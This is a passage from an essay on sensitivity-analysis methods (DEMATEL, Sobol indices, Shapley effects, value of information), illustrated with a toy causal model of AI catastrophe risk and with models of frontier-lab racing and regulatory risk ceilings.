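Changing the probabilities can move racing from last place to first without adding or removing an arrow. Suppose a race always brings both a fast takeoff and autonomous deployment, neither happens without a race, and alignment works with a probability of 30% instead of 50%. Racing then changes the risk by 42 points, deployment by 31.5, alignment by 30 and takeoff by 10.5.

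Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, found a similar problem in networks of on–off variables. They tested all 64 sets of rules that could run on one wiring diagram with three variables. Two methods that use only the wiring predicted that changing the first variable would be enough to steer the network from any state to any other. It was enough in only eight of the 64 networks. Even among the 20 in which every link made a difference, it was enough in only four.

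Racing can still rank last after the experts update their scores. Suppose they raise racing's scores for takeoff and deployment from 1 to 3, the highest available. Racing's row total becomes 10, so DEMATEL divides every score by 10. In the catastrophe column, racing then scores 0.15 and takeoff 0.20, even though racing's real effect is much larger than takeoff's.

The links to open release and secrecy cause this error. If the experts left out both variables, racing's row total would fall from 10 to 6, and its score in the catastrophe column would rise to 0.42, ahead of takeoff's 0.33. Reading only that column therefore doesn't fully remove the influence of irrelevant links. They still affect the divisor, and a larger divisor shrinks two-step paths more than direct ones.

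Real effect sizes don't need a divisor in a diagram without loops. In the strong-racing version, the two paths contribute 0.90 × 10.5 = 9.45 points and 0.50 × 22.5 = 11.25 points, which add up to the correct total of 20.7 points.

Analysts may be able to rank uncertainties without knowing effect sizes precisely. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (2013) reports that networks used for diagnosis were surprisingly robust to imprecise probabilities. The ranking in the weak-racing version is fairly robust too. If racing affected takeoff and deployment equally, it would have to change the probability of each by about 32 points to match takeoff's effect on risk. An analyst can therefore put racing last without knowing whether the true figure is 5 or 20 points, but can't rank racing against takeoff if the figure could be either 10 or 50.

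### What the variance adds

In the weak-racing version, the variance shares follow the same order as the effects, but with much wider gaps. Alignment's effect is about ten times racing's, but its share of the variance is about 92 times racing's. Variance depends on the square of an effect, so the first-order Sobol index makes a small effect look even smaller. Preventing a 3.3-point change in the risk of a catastrophe could still be worth a great deal of money.

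The four shares total only about 72%. Most of the remaining variance comes from interactions, because deployment and takeoff matter only if alignment fails. The total Sobol indices, which include these interactions, are 73% for alignment, 43% for deployment, 14% for takeoff and zero for racing. Racing's total index is zero because learning whether developers raced adds nothing once we know the other three answers.

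Shapley effects divide all the variance among the inputs: 59% to alignment, 31% to deployment, 9.5% to takeoff and 0.3% to racing. According to *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), when inputs are independent, a Shapley effect is at least as large as the first-order index and no larger than the total index. Racing's first-order index (0.5%) is higher than its total index (zero) because racing is correlated with takeoff and deployment.

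This correlation matters much more in the strong-racing version. There the four first-order shares of the variance add up to 102%, because a fast takeoff is evidence that developers raced, and so that people deployed AI autonomously. Takeoff's share therefore includes part of racing's effect. It more than triples, from 5.3% to 16.7%, although setting takeoff changes the risk by 10.5 points in both versions.

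In the model, risk is 27.8% in futures with a fast takeoff and 7.1% in those with a slow one, a gap of nearly 21 points. Slowing takeoff without stopping the race would close only about half that gap. The variance shares for racing and takeoff are almost equal, which is useful for deciding which of the two to forecast but would badly mislead someone deciding which to prevent.

### How the price of a safeguard changes the ranking

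*Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) calls information value the most powerful method of sensitivity analysis because it measures a variable by its effect on the decision. In the weak-racing version, the risk is 15.8%, so the government should buy the safeguard if it learns nothing more. Learning more about a variable is valuable only if it could bring the estimated risk below 10%, which would save the government the cost of the safeguard.

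If the government learns that alignment works, the risk is zero and the government saves 5 units. The chance of this is 50%, so learning whether alignment works is worth 2.5 units. Learning that nobody will deploy AI autonomously also saves 5 units, but the chance of that is 30%, so learning whether anyone will do so is worth 1.5 units.

Takeoff speed accounts for 5.3% of the variance, but learning it in advance has no value, because even a slow takeoff leaves a risk of 10.4%, just above the level at which the safeguard is worth buying. If the safeguard costs 5.5 units, however, it is worth buying only when the risk is above 11%. The government would then skip it if it knew takeoff would be slow, so learning the takeoff speed becomes worth 0.14 units. Learning whether there will be a race is still worth nothing, because the risk is 14.1% even without one.

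Two answers can be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone. With the safeguard at 5 units, learning only about takeoff or only about racing has no value. But if the government learns that there will be neither a race nor a fast takeoff, the risk is 9.75%, and the government should skip the safeguard. Learning both answers is worth about 0.03 units, which is tiny here, but an analyst who discarded every question with zero information value on its own would miss such pairs.

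Inputs can also be worth less together than separately. Learning about both alignment and deployment is worth 3.25 units, less than the 4-unit sum of their separate values, because sometimes either answer alone would have been enough reason to skip the safeguard. Straub and colleagues point out that the value of learning a group of inputs doesn't generally equal the sum of their separate values, and can be higher or lower.

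They also propose a simpler measure, the probability that an answer will change the decision. In the weak-racing version, this is 50% for alignment, 30% for deployment and zero for the others. The measure ignores how much each change is worth, so its ranking can differ from one based on value. Straub and colleagues give an invented example of a choice between three protection systems. Learning the typical size of the load would change the choice 37% of the time and be worth €336,000. Learning the strength of the cheapest system would change it slightly less often, 36% of the time, but be worth €459,000.

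In the strong-racing version, learning about racing is worth 0.73 units and learning about takeoff is worth 0.72. The risk is about 7% either without a race or with a slow takeoff, so learning that either is the case would persuade the government to skip the safeguard. Here too, takeoff is nearly as informative as racing, but changing it is only about half as effective.

### Racing in a calibrated model

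Whether the weak or the strong version is closer to reality depends on how much racing changes what developers do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When the labs race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk is 75%. When they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is about 6%. This 69-percentage-point difference in risk is more than three times the effect of racing in the strong version and about 20 times its effect in the weak version.

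Racing is this important in Gan's model because a slower takeoff gives safety researchers more time, and what they learn reduces the danger of every later system. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The result depends on these assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence that racing is so dangerous.

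Gan also divides the effect of racing between two causes: the contest for the prize, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the other cause first lowers the risk to 33%, which leaves the contest responsible for only 39% of the gap. An analyst who reported only one order could therefore rank the contest as either the larger or the smaller cause. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley effects do, gives the contest 65%.

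The two models also differ on open release. In the invented model, racing affects open release, which affects nothing, whereas in Gan's model open release affects racing. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with delays, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what they publish. Still, reversing that one arrow in the invented model could make open release a way to stop the race.

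How much racing matters in Gan's model also depends on how productive safety research is, and this productivity plays a similar role to alignment in the invented model. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra months, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines how this uncertainty affects a regulator who wants to promise both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay of 12 months. With that delay, takeoff can last at most 30 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, for a total of about 17 months.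 If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work takes more than 30 months and no plan can keep both promises.

Better evidence about the research's productivity is therefore valuable, even though it doesn't make the research more productive. Under a cautious plan that would work even if the research were much less productive than assumed, customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. If the regulator could rely on the assumed productivity, a similar kind of plan could reduce that loss to as little as 4.1%. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator setting the rules today would have to choose between the larger loss and the risk of breaking a promise.
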